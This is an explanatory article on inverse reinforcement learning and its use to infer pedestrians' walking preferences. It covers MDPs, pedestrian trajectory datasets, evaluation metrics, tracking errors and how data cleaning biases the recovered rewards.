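# Inverse reinforcement learning: recovering reward functions from human demonstrations

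## What inverse reinforcement learning does

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from a record of its behaviour. The agent might be a driver, a helicopter pilot or a person crossing a station hall. The goals are expressed as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state, action or transition, such that an agent seeking a high total would behave much as the record shows. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a designer supplies the reward and a program finds good behaviour by trial and error. IRL is called inverse because it starts with the behaviour and infers the reward. Researchers also use the name for the family of methods used to try to solve this problem.

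Much of the interest in inverse reinforcement learning comes from how hard it is to write rewards by hand. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) give the example of a car merging onto a congested motorway. A designer might give +1 for an action that reduces the difference between the car's speed and the traffic's, and −1 for one that increases it. This reward leaves out the distances to the cars in front and behind, and each added term must be weighted against the others, usually by trial and error. Recordings of people merging already exist, which makes them an appealing source for the weights.

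### The forward problem

IRL inverts a calculation, and the calculation is easier to follow in its ordinary direction first. Reinforcement learning and IRL share one description of a decision problem, the Markov decision process (MDP). It has five parts:

- a set of states S, such as the positions a walker can occupy;
- a set of actions A, such as a step in one of eight directions;
- the dynamics T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to the next state s′;
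- the reward function R(s, a), written here for a state and an action together;
- the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. An agent with a small discount factor γ hardly looks ahead, and small changes in γ can have a large effect. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away carries about 35% of the weight of the same reward now; with γ = 0.99, it carries about 90%.

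A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value in a state s is the discounted total of reward that an agent following the policy can expect from there on, with s₀ = s:

V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The Q-function splits off the first step. It is the expected total for taking action a now, whether or not the policy would pick it, and following the policy afterwards:

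Q^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′), with the sum over all next states s′.

For a walker about to step left, Q is the penalty for that step plus the total penalty for the rest of the walk from wherever the step ends.

Solving an MDP means finding a policy whose value is as high as possible in every state. Write V⋆ and Q⋆ for the value and Q-function of such an optimal policy. They satisfy Bellman's equation:

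V⋆(s) = maxₐ Q⋆(s, a) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V⋆(s′) ]

In words, the best total from a state is the reward for the first action plus the discounted best total from wherever that action leads, with the action chosen to make this sum as large as possible. Although V⋆ appears on both sides, the equation has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. Rawat and Rust (2026) give the standard reason in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Applying the right-hand side to any two guesses for V⋆ shrinks the gap between them to at most γ times its former size. Repeated substitution from any starting guess therefore converges to the solution, and an agent that knows V⋆ need only take the action with the largest Q⋆ in each state.

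### The inverse problem

Now remove R. The states, actions, dynamics and discount factor stay, and the literature calls what remains an MDP without reward. In place of the reward comes a set of demonstrations. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and, where the recording has them, actions of the demonstrator, the person or agent whose behaviour it is:

(s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁), …, (sₙ, aₙ)

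Arora and Doshi define the task as finding the reward that best explains these sequences, or the demonstrator's whole policy if it is available.

Finding the reward that best explains behaviour requires an assumption about how behaviour follows from reward, called the demonstrator model. The simplest model assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally. Bellman's equation generally gives one best action in each state, but real people in the same state do different things, and Rawat and Rust point out that such a model cannot account for this variation. Most IRL methods therefore assume some form of noisy optimality, as Skalse and Abate (2024) observe in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They add that under most such models, several different rewards fit the same behaviour.

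A recovered reward is often used to compute a policy. This two-stage approach first infers the reward R, then solves the forward problem with that R, perhaps for an environment where no demonstrations were recorded. In practice the stages overlap, because testing each candidate reward typically requires computing how an agent with that reward would behave, which is itself a forward problem. Rawat and Rust put one round of repeated substitution at the order of |A| × |S|² arithmetic operations, unless the problem has some special structure to exploit. The number of states grows quickly as variables are added. With 100 grid values per variable, a walker's two position coordinates make 10,000 states, and adding two velocity coordinates makes 100 million.

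### Three paths past a standing group

In an invented example of the inverse problem, a pedestrian can take three paths past a group of people standing and talking. Each path has two features (measured properties of a state or path): its length in metres and its number of close passes, which are the times it brings the pedestrian within a fixed distance of someone in the group. An observer watches 100 pedestrians.

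| Path | Length (m) | Close passes | Walkers out of 100 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 20 | −(10w₁ + 2w₂) |
| B | 11 | 1 | 50 | −(11w₁ + w₂) |
| C | 13 | 0 | 30 | −13w₁ |

The last column comes from the assumption that every walker's reward has the form

R = −(w₁ × length + w₂ × close passes)

Here w₁ is the penalty for each metre walked and w₂ the penalty for each close pass, in the same arbitrary units. A weighted sum of features like this one is a standard form of reward in IRL. The observer knows everything in the table except the two weights. Choosing B over A means walking one extra metre to avoid one close pass, and choosing C over B means walking two extra metres to avoid one more. As an MDP, this example has a single state with three actions. Its dynamics are deterministic, and the discount factor has no effect because the episode ends after one choice.

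### Where the idea came from

Control engineers posed a version of the question decades before machine learning researchers did. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, started from a control law, which corresponds to a policy, and set out to "find all performance indices for which this control law is optimal". A performance index corresponds to the reward. Kalman gave a complete answer, but only for linear systems with a single control variable, a fully measurable state and quadratic losses.

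A year later, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) applied the problem to people in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA. Earlier writers had described the human operator of a control system as optimising by some internal criterion that they could not specify. To identify it, Obermayer and Muckler took mathematical models of human operators from the literature and computed the performance indices under which those models would be optimal. The data were inconclusive, though some trends were consistent with operators who optimise. The report also describes a problem that persists in the field. If the loss function can be chosen freely, any control system can be optimal, even an unstable one, so the choice must be restricted before an answer means much.

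The machine-learning version dates from Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. According to Adams, Cody and Beling (2022), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, Russell asked what reward an agent is optimising, given its behaviour over time and in varying circumstances, measurements of the information it receives, and a model of the environment. Later formulations tend to omit the measurements of incoming information and mostly assume that the demonstrator sees the whole state. Russell proposed no algorithm, but Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave two for an observer who knows the demonstrator's entire policy and one for an observer who has only recorded trajectories.

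*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) credits Kalman with the first formulation of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), while Adams and colleagues credit Russell. The difference may matter little now, since Adams and colleagues also judge that inverse optimal control and IRL have become one subject with two names.

Economists independently developed much the same mathematics. In dynamic discrete choice, which Rawat and Rust trace to the 1980s, they estimate people's preferences from sequences of choices, again using an MDP. They wanted to predict how people would respond to policies that no government had yet tried. Denmark, for instance, has long taxed new cars very heavily and with little variation, so past behaviour alone gives little evidence of what a lower tax would do. Researchers estimated what Danish car owners care about and then computed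 the choices they would make under other tax rates. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel could leave most citizens better off, increase revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

### Why infer a reward at all

The obvious alternative is behaviour cloning, which learns the map from states to actions directly from the demonstrations, without a reward. It does not require the researcher to solve the forward problem repeatedly, so the extra work of inferring a reward needs a justification.

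One reason is that a reward can be compact. Two weights determine every entry in the last column of the pedestrian table, and the same two would determine the entries for a thousand more paths. Arora and Doshi cite a well-known helicopter project in which researchers recovered an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features, then used them with reinforcement learning to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. But compactness depends on the reward one chooses to fit. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, a model of route preferences from Google Maps, has 360 million parameters, estimated from 110 million trips. Though far from compact, it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

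A stronger reason is transfer, which means using a learned reward in a new environment. A policy depends on the dynamics of the demonstrator's environment. Arora and Doshi argue that even a slight change, such as more noise in the outcomes of actions, can make a copied policy unusable while the reward stays as good as before. The pedestrian example is a cruder illustration. If the group moves and three different paths open up, knowing that 20 walkers took A, 50 took B and 30 took C doesn't help, but the weights can be used to score any path whose length and number of close passes are known.

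Experiments support the claim under some conditions. Adams and colleagues report that Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013) compared policies computed from an inferred reward with policies learned directly. Direct learning did better when the reward was complicated and the dynamics stayed fixed, because inferring the reward mostly added error. IRL did clearly better when the reward was simple or the experimenters changed the dynamics. The same group later found that IRL could also do better with complicated rewards if it had a good representation of the reward and the dynamics. The case for inferring a reward is therefore weaker when the policy will be used in exactly the same environment as the demonstrations. Even for new environments, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say only that a reward can transfer "in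 principle", because demonstrations under one set of dynamics may not determine the parts of the reward that matter under another.

### Imitation and preference

Another reason to recover the reward is that it may express what the person wants. The field has had both this aim and the separate aim of reproducing skilled behaviour from early on. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* proposes the method for acquiring skills from an expert and for finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) likewise treat learning a policy and learning the reward for its own sake as separate tasks.

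The two purposes call for different tests. Skalse and Abate note that when the goal is imitation, the learned reward need not match the demonstrator's true intentions as long as it helps produce the right behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004) give a guarantee of this kind in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function, but its policy performs close to the expert's, as measured by that unknown reward.

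Arora and Doshi turn this idea into a measure called the inverse learning error, which is the difference in value between the demonstrator's policy and the learned one when both are scored by the true reward. They prefer it to comparing the learned and true rewards number by number, since rewards on different scales can lead to the same optimal policy. They also prefer it to counting the states where the policies disagree, since one wrong action in a crucial state can ruin a task. But computing the error requires the true reward, so the measure only works in tests where the experimenter wrote that reward.

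A model can predict a person's behaviour well and still be wrong about their preferences. Steinhardt and Evans, who discuss IRL as a proposed way for AI systems to learn human values, give the example of someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person simply enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. But it is wrong about what the person cares about, and a system that acted on it could give them more boring tasks.

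Both purposes arise in the walking example too. The builder of a delivery robot may be content with any w₁ and w₂ that make the robot pass groups the way people do. An architect deciding how wide to make a corridor needs the ratio w₂/w₁, which is the number of extra metres a walker would accept to avoid one close pass. A wrong ratio would mislead the architect even if the forecast of how many people take each path were perfect.

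## Choosing the demonstrations: pedestrian and crowd datasets

The observer in the three-path example had more information than real recordings provide: each walker's path, its length and its number of close passes. In practice, a camera or range sensor records a place, and software or human annotators convert the recording into rows, each with a time, a person's identity number and a position on the ground. One person's rows, in time order, make one demonstration. Researchers who apply IRL to walking mostly use public datasets. Their choice of dataset largely determines which encounters the method can learn from and which facts about the walkers it must infer.

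### The main recordings

Two small datasets from the late 2000s, ETH and UCY, are still the field's common benchmark. ETH covers a university entrance and a street scene called Hotel, and UCY covers a street called Zara and part of a university campus. In *Crowds by example*, Lerner, Chrysanthou and Lischinski (2007) simulated crowds using tracked video of real ones. Each simulated walker searches the recorded examples for a situation like its own and copies the path that a real person took. The Stanford Drone Dataset is larger and covers more kinds of traffic. *Learning Social Etiquette*, which introduced it, describes pedestrians sharing a campus with cyclists, skateboarders, cars, buses and golf carts.

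The ATC dataset is much larger. Researchers covered about 900 square metres of a shopping centre in Osaka with 49 three-dimensional range sensors, according to ATR's *Datasets from the ATC shopping center*. They recorded on 92 days between October 2012 and November 2013, generally Wednesdays and Sundays, from morning until evening. Fahad, Chen and Guo inferred a reward from this data in *Learning How Pedestrians Navigate*. They put the total at about 3.25 million pedestrians and 128,692 km of walking, or about 40 metres per person.

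The figures below for ETH, UCY and Stanford Drone come from *OpenTraj* (Amirian, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which compares datasets for predicting human movement. The figures for inD, a dataset of drone recordings of road junctions in Aachen, come from *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026).

| Dataset | Place | Sensor | Number tracked | Recording time | Besides position |
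|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH, university scene | university entrance | camera above | 360 people | 13 min | – |
| ETH, Hotel | street | camera above | 390 people | 12 min | – |
| UCY, Zara | street | camera above | 489 people | 18 min | rough gaze direction |
| UCY, Students | campus | camera above | 967 people | 11.5 min | rough gaze direction |
| Stanford Drone (three scenes) | campus | drone | 2,110 people | 104 min | type of road user |
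| inD | four junctions | drone | 13,599 road users | about 10 h | type, velocity, heading |
| ATC | shopping centre | 49 range sensors | about 3.25 million people | 92 days | height, velocity, facing angle |

Papers differ on how many scenes the Stanford Drone Dataset contains. Amirian and colleagues describe the whole dataset as eight scenes, while Xiang, Yin and colleagues (2024) count 20 in *SocialCVAE*, so two papers that report results on it may have divided the data differently.

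Other datasets offer a different viewpoint or more control over the walkers. JRDB comes from sensors on a robot moving among people. Chandra, Karnan and colleagues (2024) class JRDB, ETH and UCY as sparse crowds in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds*. They also recorded their own denser dataset, Speedway, at a busy campus intersection. THÖR-MAGNI contains indoor motion-capture recordings of volunteers.

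A dataset's size matters less than how often the people in it get in each other's way. Amirian and colleagues divided the number of people in view by the area of the scene and found that most datasets stay below 0.1 people per square metre. In inD and two of the Stanford scenes, the density is below 0.02. People cluster, and the density close to a given walker can reach about 4 per square metre, but most paths are still nearly straight. Over 4.8 seconds, the straight-line distance between a path's ends is almost always more than 90% of the distance walked.

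This is a problem for IRL, because a walker's path is evidence of how they weigh two features only when those features conflict. Someone who crosses an empty square in a straight line takes the shortest path, which is consistent with any penalty w₂ for close passes. Everyone in the three-path example had to trade extra metres against close passes, but many real walkers never face such a choice, so a dataset with a million paths may contain far fewer informative demonstrations.

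### Datasets from 2025 and 2026

Newer datasets mostly add places or labels. For *Pedestrian Trajectory Dataset of Public European Squares*, Wolff, Perry and colleagues (2026) recorded public webcams in 39 squares. Their main set covers four half-hours per square in June 2024, avoiding rain and events such as markets. They later added recordings of four squares in other seasons. The full dataset has 193 hours of video and about 348,000 tracks. This variety would help researchers check whether a reward inferred in one square holds in another.

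In *Attribute-Aware Crowd Generation*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) present CAT, a labelled dataset of 4,048 people in six scenes, including a primary school, a shopping street and a crossroads. Four annotators marked each person's age group (child or adult), mode of transport, phone use and whether they were accompanying a child. They kept a label if at least three of the four agreed, and otherwise discussed the case. Children walked at 0.90 metres per second on average and adults on foot at 1.09. When phone users stopped, they stood still for a median of 7.6 seconds, compared with 3.5 for adults on foot. A single set of reward weights fitted to everyone in these scenes would average over people who walk rather differently.

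*Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (2025) describes a dataset of pedestrians filmed from a vehicle in unstructured traffic, with behaviour labels for each frame. One label marks a child with an adult, on the grounds that such a pair moves differently from someone alone.

### The standard test

*Where Do You Go?* (2025) describes the test that nearly all researchers working on ETH and UCY use. They divide the data into five scenes: ETH, Hotel, Univ, Zara1 and Zara2. They train a method on four scenes and test it on the fifth, repeating this until they have tested it on every scene. For each walker, the method receives 8 positions, covering 3.2 seconds, and must predict the next 12, covering 4.8 seconds. At a normal walking pace, the predicted path is about six metres long.

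Leaving out a scene is a weak test of transfer, because Zara1 and Zara2 are recordings of the same street. A method tested on Zara1 has already learned from that street's layout in Zara2.

Two numbers summarise the errors. Write pₜ for the walker's real position at predicted step t and p̂ₜ for the prediction. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between them in metres:

ADE = (1/12) Σ ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖, with the sum over t = 1, …, 12.

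The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step, ‖p̂₁₂ − p₁₂‖. Researchers average both errors over all walkers in the scene.

People can reasonably do different things from the same starting point, such as passing a group on the left or on the right. Many researchers therefore let the method make 20 predictions for each walker and count only the best. Sukup, Bighashdel and Jancura (2026), in *Unified Pedestrian Path Prediction Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report both versions and call the best-of-20 figures minADE and minFDE. An invented case with three steps and two predictions shows how the figures relate:

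| | Error at step 1 (m) | Step 2 | Step 3 | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Prediction 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Taking each minimum separately gives a minADE of 0.4 and a minFDE of 0.3, although neither prediction achieves both. Choosing the best prediction also requires knowing what the walker went on to do, which a robot in a crowd cannot know in advance. A method can lower its best-of-20 score by spreading its guesses widely, so the score should never be compared directly with a plain ADE. For one model, Sukup and colleagues report an average ADE of 0.58 metres and an average minADE of 0.53 metres.

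Neither number measures the quality of an inferred reward. The paths are so straight that simply extending a walker's motion in a line predicts them well. Amirian and colleagues note that variants of linear prediction reached 94% of the best model's accuracy on TrajNet, a benchmark that pools ETH, UCY, Stanford Drone and another dataset. These variants don't model preferences. A reward with a badly wrong penalty for close passes could also score well if most of the test walkers meet nobody.

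### From video to ground coordinates

Before anyone can measure a path's length or count its close passes, software has to find the people in each frame, track each person across frames, and convert image positions to ground positions, and each step introduces errors.

Wolff and colleagues checked their tracking in unusual detail. In 50 sample frames, about 94% of the detections were real people, and the software found about 93% of the people present. It was less accurate at linking detections into tracks. The researchers compared a sample of 200 tracks with the video and found that about 9% followed something other than a person, such as a tree or a statue. Of the valid tracks that followed a moving person, 56.5% covered that person's whole path through the square and 16% had merged two or more people under one identity. No track of a sitting or standing person was complete, probably because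 the software relies heavily on motion to recognise someone again after an interruption.

For IRL, a broken track turns one demonstration into two short ones, and the first appears to end at a goal in the middle of the square. A merged track is worse, since it can include a sudden change of direction that nobody made.

Converting a camera view to ground coordinates usually relies on a homography, a formula that maps one flat surface onto another. A point at column u and row v of the picture lands at a position E metres east and N metres north of some chosen origin:

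E = (h₁₁u + h₁₂v + h₁₃) / (h₃₁u + h₃₂v + h₃₃)

N = (h₂₁u + h₂₂v + h₂₃) / (h₃₁u + h₃₂v + h₃₃)

The division accounts for perspective, because a pixel far from the camera covers more ground than a nearby one. Multiplying all nine h values by the same number doesn't change the result, so only eight are free, and four matched points are enough to fix them. Lee and colleagues matched kerbs, road markings and the feet of walls with the same features in satellite images, using 7 to 13 points per scene. They discarded points that disagreed with the fit by more than half a metre. They took each person's position as the middle of the bottom edge of the box around that person in the image, which is roughly where the feet are. If a bench hides someone's legs, this method places the person too far from the camera.

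The fitted formula had a root-mean-square error of 0.137 metres at its reference points across all six scenes. This figure is probably optimistic, since the researchers measured the error at the same points they had used for the fit. The scene with the smallest error, the primary school, had only seven points. These give 14 coordinates for eight unknowns, so a close fit is not very surprising.

A homography also assumes flat ground, and Lee and colleagues left out one scene because its ground level varied. Wolff and colleagues found that accuracy varied greatly between sites. The average error was 0.3 metres in Zlín, where the paving forms a grid that is easy to match. In Ozórkow, which has only irregular features, the average was 2.58 metres and the largest error was 10.9 metres. Two people standing close together will usually have similar position errors, so the error in the distance between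 them will usually be smaller than these figures. But an error of even 0.3 metres in that distance can change whether an encounter counts as a close pass.

### What the recordings leave out

Most reward functions for walking depend on the pedestrian's intended destination, because a path is long or short only in relation to a destination. Hardly any recordings of passers-by include one, so researchers usually substitute the last recorded position. Baghi and Dudek (2021), in *Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated walker on UCY by removing one pedestrian at a time and putting the simulated one in their place. The simulated walker's goal was the spot where the real person's track ended, and an attempt succeeded if it came within 10 cm of that spot without a collision.

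The endpoint of a recorded track is a reasonable guess at the goal of someone who walks straight through the scene, although the track often ends at the edge of the camera's view and the real destination lies beyond. The guess fails when a person changes their mind, for example by setting off towards a café, seeing that it is closed and turning back to the station. If the station is taken as the goal, the first half of the path looks like a pointless detour, and the method has to explain it through the reward, perhaps as a strong dislike of a group that happened to be standing nearby. Giving a method the true endpoint as its goal also compromises the standard test, because FDE measures how closely the method predicts that endpoint.

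Attention is almost as hard to recover. The ATC data include the angle each person faces, and UCY includes a rough gaze direction, which Baghi and Dudek did not use. Neither records what the person noticed. Xiang and colleagues left phone distraction and states of mind out of their model because ETH, UCY and Stanford Drone have no ground truth for them. A walker who brushes past a stranger while reading a message may dislike close passes as much as anyone. The new phone labels in CAT help with this case. *EgoTraj* (2026) goes further. It contains 10.7 hours of recordings, covering 46.73 km, that the walkers made themselves, with annotations of what they looked at and their short-term intentions. Annotators inferred the intentions, so they are not the walkers' own account of where they meant to go.

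Friends walk close together on purpose. In CAT, adults on foot had someone moving along with them, within 1.5 metres and at a similar speed, in 37% of the frames in which they were moving. A method that cannot tell friends from strangers will treat every such frame as evidence that people do not mind being close to others. *Proxemics and Permeability of the Pedestrian Group* (2025) uses separately published group labels for ETH, Hotel and a UCY campus scene. ATR's *Dataset: Pedestrian tracking with group annotations* labels companions for four hours on each of six ATC days, though one person did all the labelling.

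When Baghi and Dudek tested their method, their simulated walkers entered other people's space, defined as anything within 1.2 metres, less often than the real pedestrians did. The simulated walkers were always alone, and Baghi and Dudek suggest that groups cause many of the real intrusions.

The actions are missing too. A pedestrian's action might be a choice of speed and direction, but a tracker records only the resulting positions. Fahad and colleagues divided the floor into a grid and defined an action as a move to a neighbouring cell, which they assumed always succeeds. Researchers can instead estimate continuous speeds by dividing the change in position by the time between frames, but this magnifies errors. If each position is off by about 10 cm, the accuracy reported for inD, and the errors are independent, then the speed is typically off by 0.35 metres per second for positions 0.4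 seconds apart. At inD's full rate of 25 frames per second, the error rises to 3.5 metres per second, well above walking speed. In practice, errors in neighbouring frames are related, so the true error is lower, but it is still a good reason to smooth the track or use fewer frames.

Baghi and Dudek instead inferred the reward from states alone. Their algorithm needs the probability that the current policy assigns to each demonstrated action. Since they had no recorded actions, they used the same constant for every recorded human step. They call this approximation crude but found it sufficient for training.

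A dataset may also lack information about the surroundings. *Where Do You Go?* uses video frames to recognise roads, buildings and other parts of a scene, so it excludes the Univ scene, which has no public frames.

### What cleaning does to a reward

Researchers filter or process the raw tracks before using them. Amirian and colleagues reduced every dataset to two or three positions per second, smoothed the paths, cut them into 4.8-second pieces and dropped pieces shorter than one metre. Wolff and colleagues deleted tracks lasting less than two seconds. Chandra and colleagues removed stationary people from their Speedway recordings. ATR's *Days included in the ATC pedestrian tracking dataset* marks days with tracking problems, and later studies excluded those days. Fahad and colleagues used only an open part of the ATC floor to study how pedestrians respond to each other rather than to walls.

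Each choice is sensible for its purpose, but it also affects what can be learned about the reward from the demonstrations. Smoothing flattens sudden sidesteps, some of which are tracking errors and some of which are people avoiding a collision. Removing the people who stand still leaves no evidence about why someone would wait. A reward learned from the open part of a shopping centre holds little information about how close to a wall people like to walk, which would matter if a robot used it in a corridor.

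Baghi and Dudek cleaned the UCY dataset by removing inaccessible areas, tracks with collisions and "other anomalous observations". This left 365 and 341 pedestrians in two campus recordings and 443 in the combined Zara recordings. Amirian and colleagues count 489 people in Zara. If both counts come from the same files, cleaning removed about 9% of the pedestrians in Zara.

Removing tracks that collide makes sense because pedestrians rarely walk into each other. When two tracks meet, the most likely explanation is often that the tracker misplaced someone or swapped two identities. A reward fitted to such tracks would make people appear nearly indifferent to bumping into strangers. But the rule also selects on the behaviour that the reward is supposed to explain. People who pass very close to others are more likely to have tracks that touch, through real contact or a small measurement error,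 so the rule removes them more often than people who keep their distance.

Suppose that cleaning deletes 10 of the 20 walkers on path A in the three-path example and 5 of the 50 on path B. Among those who took A or B, the share who chose B, walking an extra metre to avoid a close pass, rises from 71% to 82%. A method that fits the weights to these shares will infer a stronger dislike of close passes, even though no one's preferences have changed. A robot that used the result might keep further away from people than people keep from each other. Some designers would welcome that, but they should know that part of the caution came from the cleaning.

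Deleting a track can also distort the demonstrations of the people who remain. Baghi and Dudek used UCY both for the demonstrations and to place the other pedestrians in their simulation. If a deleted person is also missing from the simulated crowd, anyone who stepped aside for that person appears to have done so for no reason.

It is unclear how large these effects are in UCY, because Baghi and Dudek did not compare rewards learned with and without the deleted tracks. That comparison would be easy to run. If the two rewards gave nearly the same balance between distance and close passes, the cleaning would be harmless for estimating that balance. If they differed, a researcher would need to check the video to separate real contacts from tracking errors.

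### Filming passers-by or steering a robot

Demonstrations can also come from a person steering a robot through a crowd while the robot records its sensor readings and the commands it receives. Fahad and colleagues describe earlier work in which a person drove a robotic wheelchair by hand through the situations it was meant to handle. SCAND, which Chandra and colleagues use as one of their test sets, does this on a larger scale, with people steering mobile robots among pedestrians.

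Steering the robot solves several of the problems above. The operator's commands are the actions, and the researchers can write down the goal before each run. The demonstrations also come from the same robot that will later use the reward. Baghi and Dudek point out that a person and a robot often have very different actions available. A pedestrian can step sideways or turn a shoulder to let someone by, which a wheeled robot generally cannot, so the robot may be unable to follow a filmed path.

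Including the robot's view is another advantage, because a camera high above a square can see people whom a robot at ground level would miss. *Towards Rich, Portable, and Large-Scale Pedestrian Data Collection* uses a camera on a cart to stand in for a robot's sensors, while a separate system tracks everyone present. In one example, two pedestrians at the back are partly or completely hidden from the cart. If demonstrations are recorded only from above, the reward may depend on features that the robot cannot measure when it needs them.

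Demonstrations in which an operator steers a robot are much scarcer, though, because each hour of data takes an hour of someone's work, whereas ATR's sensors could record a whole shopping centre all day with no effort from the shoppers. Steering also changes how people behave. Passers-by may stare at a robot or give it more room than they would give a person, and the operator knows that the run is a demonstration. The data therefore reflect the operator's opinion about how a robot should behave among people. That may be the right thing to learn for someone building a delivery robot, but an architect planning a corridor has to film the pedestrians themselves.

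## Describing walking as a decision problem

Before learning starts, a researcher has to turn recorded positions into the states, actions and dynamics of an MDP, and choose the features that the reward will weigh. These choices restrict what the method can find. A reward cannot include a dislike of walking near walls if the model contains no walls. If every walker in the model moves at one speed, the method cannot represent someone who slows down to let a stranger pass.

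### Grid cells

The simplest description is a grid over the ground. The state is the cell the walker occupies, and each action is a move to one of the eight neighbouring cells, as in *Improved Activity Forecasting for Generating Trajectories* (2019). *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kathuria, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides a 6 × 6 metre area into 60 × 60 cells and allows five moves. Its dynamics are deterministic, meaning the walker always ends up in the chosen cell.

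Solving Bellman's equation takes much less computation when the dynamics are deterministic. With 3,600 cells and five moves, each round takes |A| × |S|², or about 65 million, operations if any state might follow any other. If each move leads to exactly one cell, the sum over next states has a single term and the count falls to |A| × |S|, or 18,000.

A grid distorts the paths somewhat. With eight directions, a straight walk at 22.5° to the grid lines becomes a zigzag about 8% longer than the real path. Most recorded paths are so nearly straight that this error can be as large as a real detour. Comparing paths on the same grid cancels only part of the error, and the rest matters because the estimated weight on an extra metre depends on measuring detours accurately.

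A plain grid also omits speed and heading. Adding them multiplies the number of states, and adding other people multiplies it far more. The figures below start from a grid of 3,600 cells.

| What the state contains | Number of states |
|---|---|
| the walker's cell | 3,600 |
| the cell and one of 8 headings | 28,800 |
| the cell, heading and one of 3 speeds | 86,400 |
| the walker's cell and one other person's cell | about 13 million |
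| the walker's cell and five other people's cells | about 2 × 10²¹ |

No computer can store a value for each of the states in the last row. Even a small addition to the state may not improve predictions. *Evaluating MEDIRL* (2024), a replication of a method that computes the reward with a neural network, found that pedestrians' movements were predicted better with a two-dimensional state than with a three-dimensional one. The three-dimensional state may have done worse because the same demonstrations had to cover more states.

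### Continuous motion

The alternative is to let position and velocity take any value. If the action is an acceleration a, held for a short time Δt, the walker's position p and velocity v change as follows:

p′ = p + v Δt + ½ a Δt²

v′ = v + a Δt

A walker in this model needs time to stop or turn, as a real one does. Baghi and Dudek use a simpler version in which the walker picks a forward speed of up to 1.5 metres per second and a change of heading every 0.04 seconds.

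A program can't go through infinitely many states one by one, so it has to approximate. Arora and Doshi describe methods that assume a demonstration is only locally optimal, meaning roughly that it is better than small variations on the same path. This avoids solving the whole forward problem, but the results are sensitive to which demonstrations the method receives. Other researchers replace the MDP with a motion planner, a program that searches directly for a high-reward path. Training a policy in simulation is another option, but it is slow. Baghi and Dudek report that an earlier method needed 72 hours of training, which they reduced to about 28 by changing its learning algorithm.

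A decision problem can have a huge number of states even when the actions are very simple. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026), 52 people played a street-crossing game in which they could move up, down, left or right, or do nothing. The state consists of 113 numbers, which change with the vehicles, the presence of a crosswalk and other details. Even if each number had only two possible values, there would be about 10³⁴ states. The method allows for people planning between 2 and 10 steps ahead. With five actions, there are 25 possible two-step sequences and almost 10 million ten-step sequences.

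A state can also include a pedestrian's intent, which no camera records. *Transferable Pedestrian Motion Prediction Models at Intersections* (2018) defines the state as a pedestrian's position, speed and intent, and the action as their heading. The method infers the intent from the path so far, so it does not need to treat the last recorded position as the goal.

### Predicting the crowd

Including the positions of a whole crowd would make the state too large, so many methods leave other people out and treat them as part of the fixed surroundings. Strictly, this breaks the Markov assumption, because a cell that is free now may be occupied two seconds later. Researchers can work around this by treating each moment as a new MDP in which the crowd stays still, and planning again when the crowd moves.

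A better forecast assumes that each neighbour keeps walking at a constant velocity. This takes almost no computation and works well for the many people who walk straight through a scene. It fails when someone steps aside, which is when a recording is most informative about the reward. A model of crowd movement learned from recordings can predict such reactions, but it needs many examples of them, and its errors may distort the recovered reward.

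*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) accounts for uncertainty by simulating 50 possible outcomes for each action a robot might take. This is more realistic than a deterministic model, but it requires 50 simulations per action instead of one.

### Building features

Most features for walking describe the goal, the surroundings or other people. The distances to the goal and the nearest wall are simple to calculate once the researcher knows where the goal and walls are. Crowd density is a count of people in or near a cell. Relative speed and heading matter because someone a metre ahead, walking the same way at the same pace, is hardly in the way, whereas someone approaching from the same spot will arrive in under a second.

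Social-force terms come from a model by Helbing and Molnár in which a walker is attracted to a goal and repelled by other people. A simple repulsion term sums exp(−d/B) over the neighbours, where d is the distance to each one and B sets how fast the effect fades. With B = 1 metre, a neighbour contributes 0.37 at one metre, 0.14 at two and 0.02 at four. This term changes gradually with distance, whereas the close-pass feature in the three-path example changes abruptly at a fixed distance. The researcher still has to choose B.

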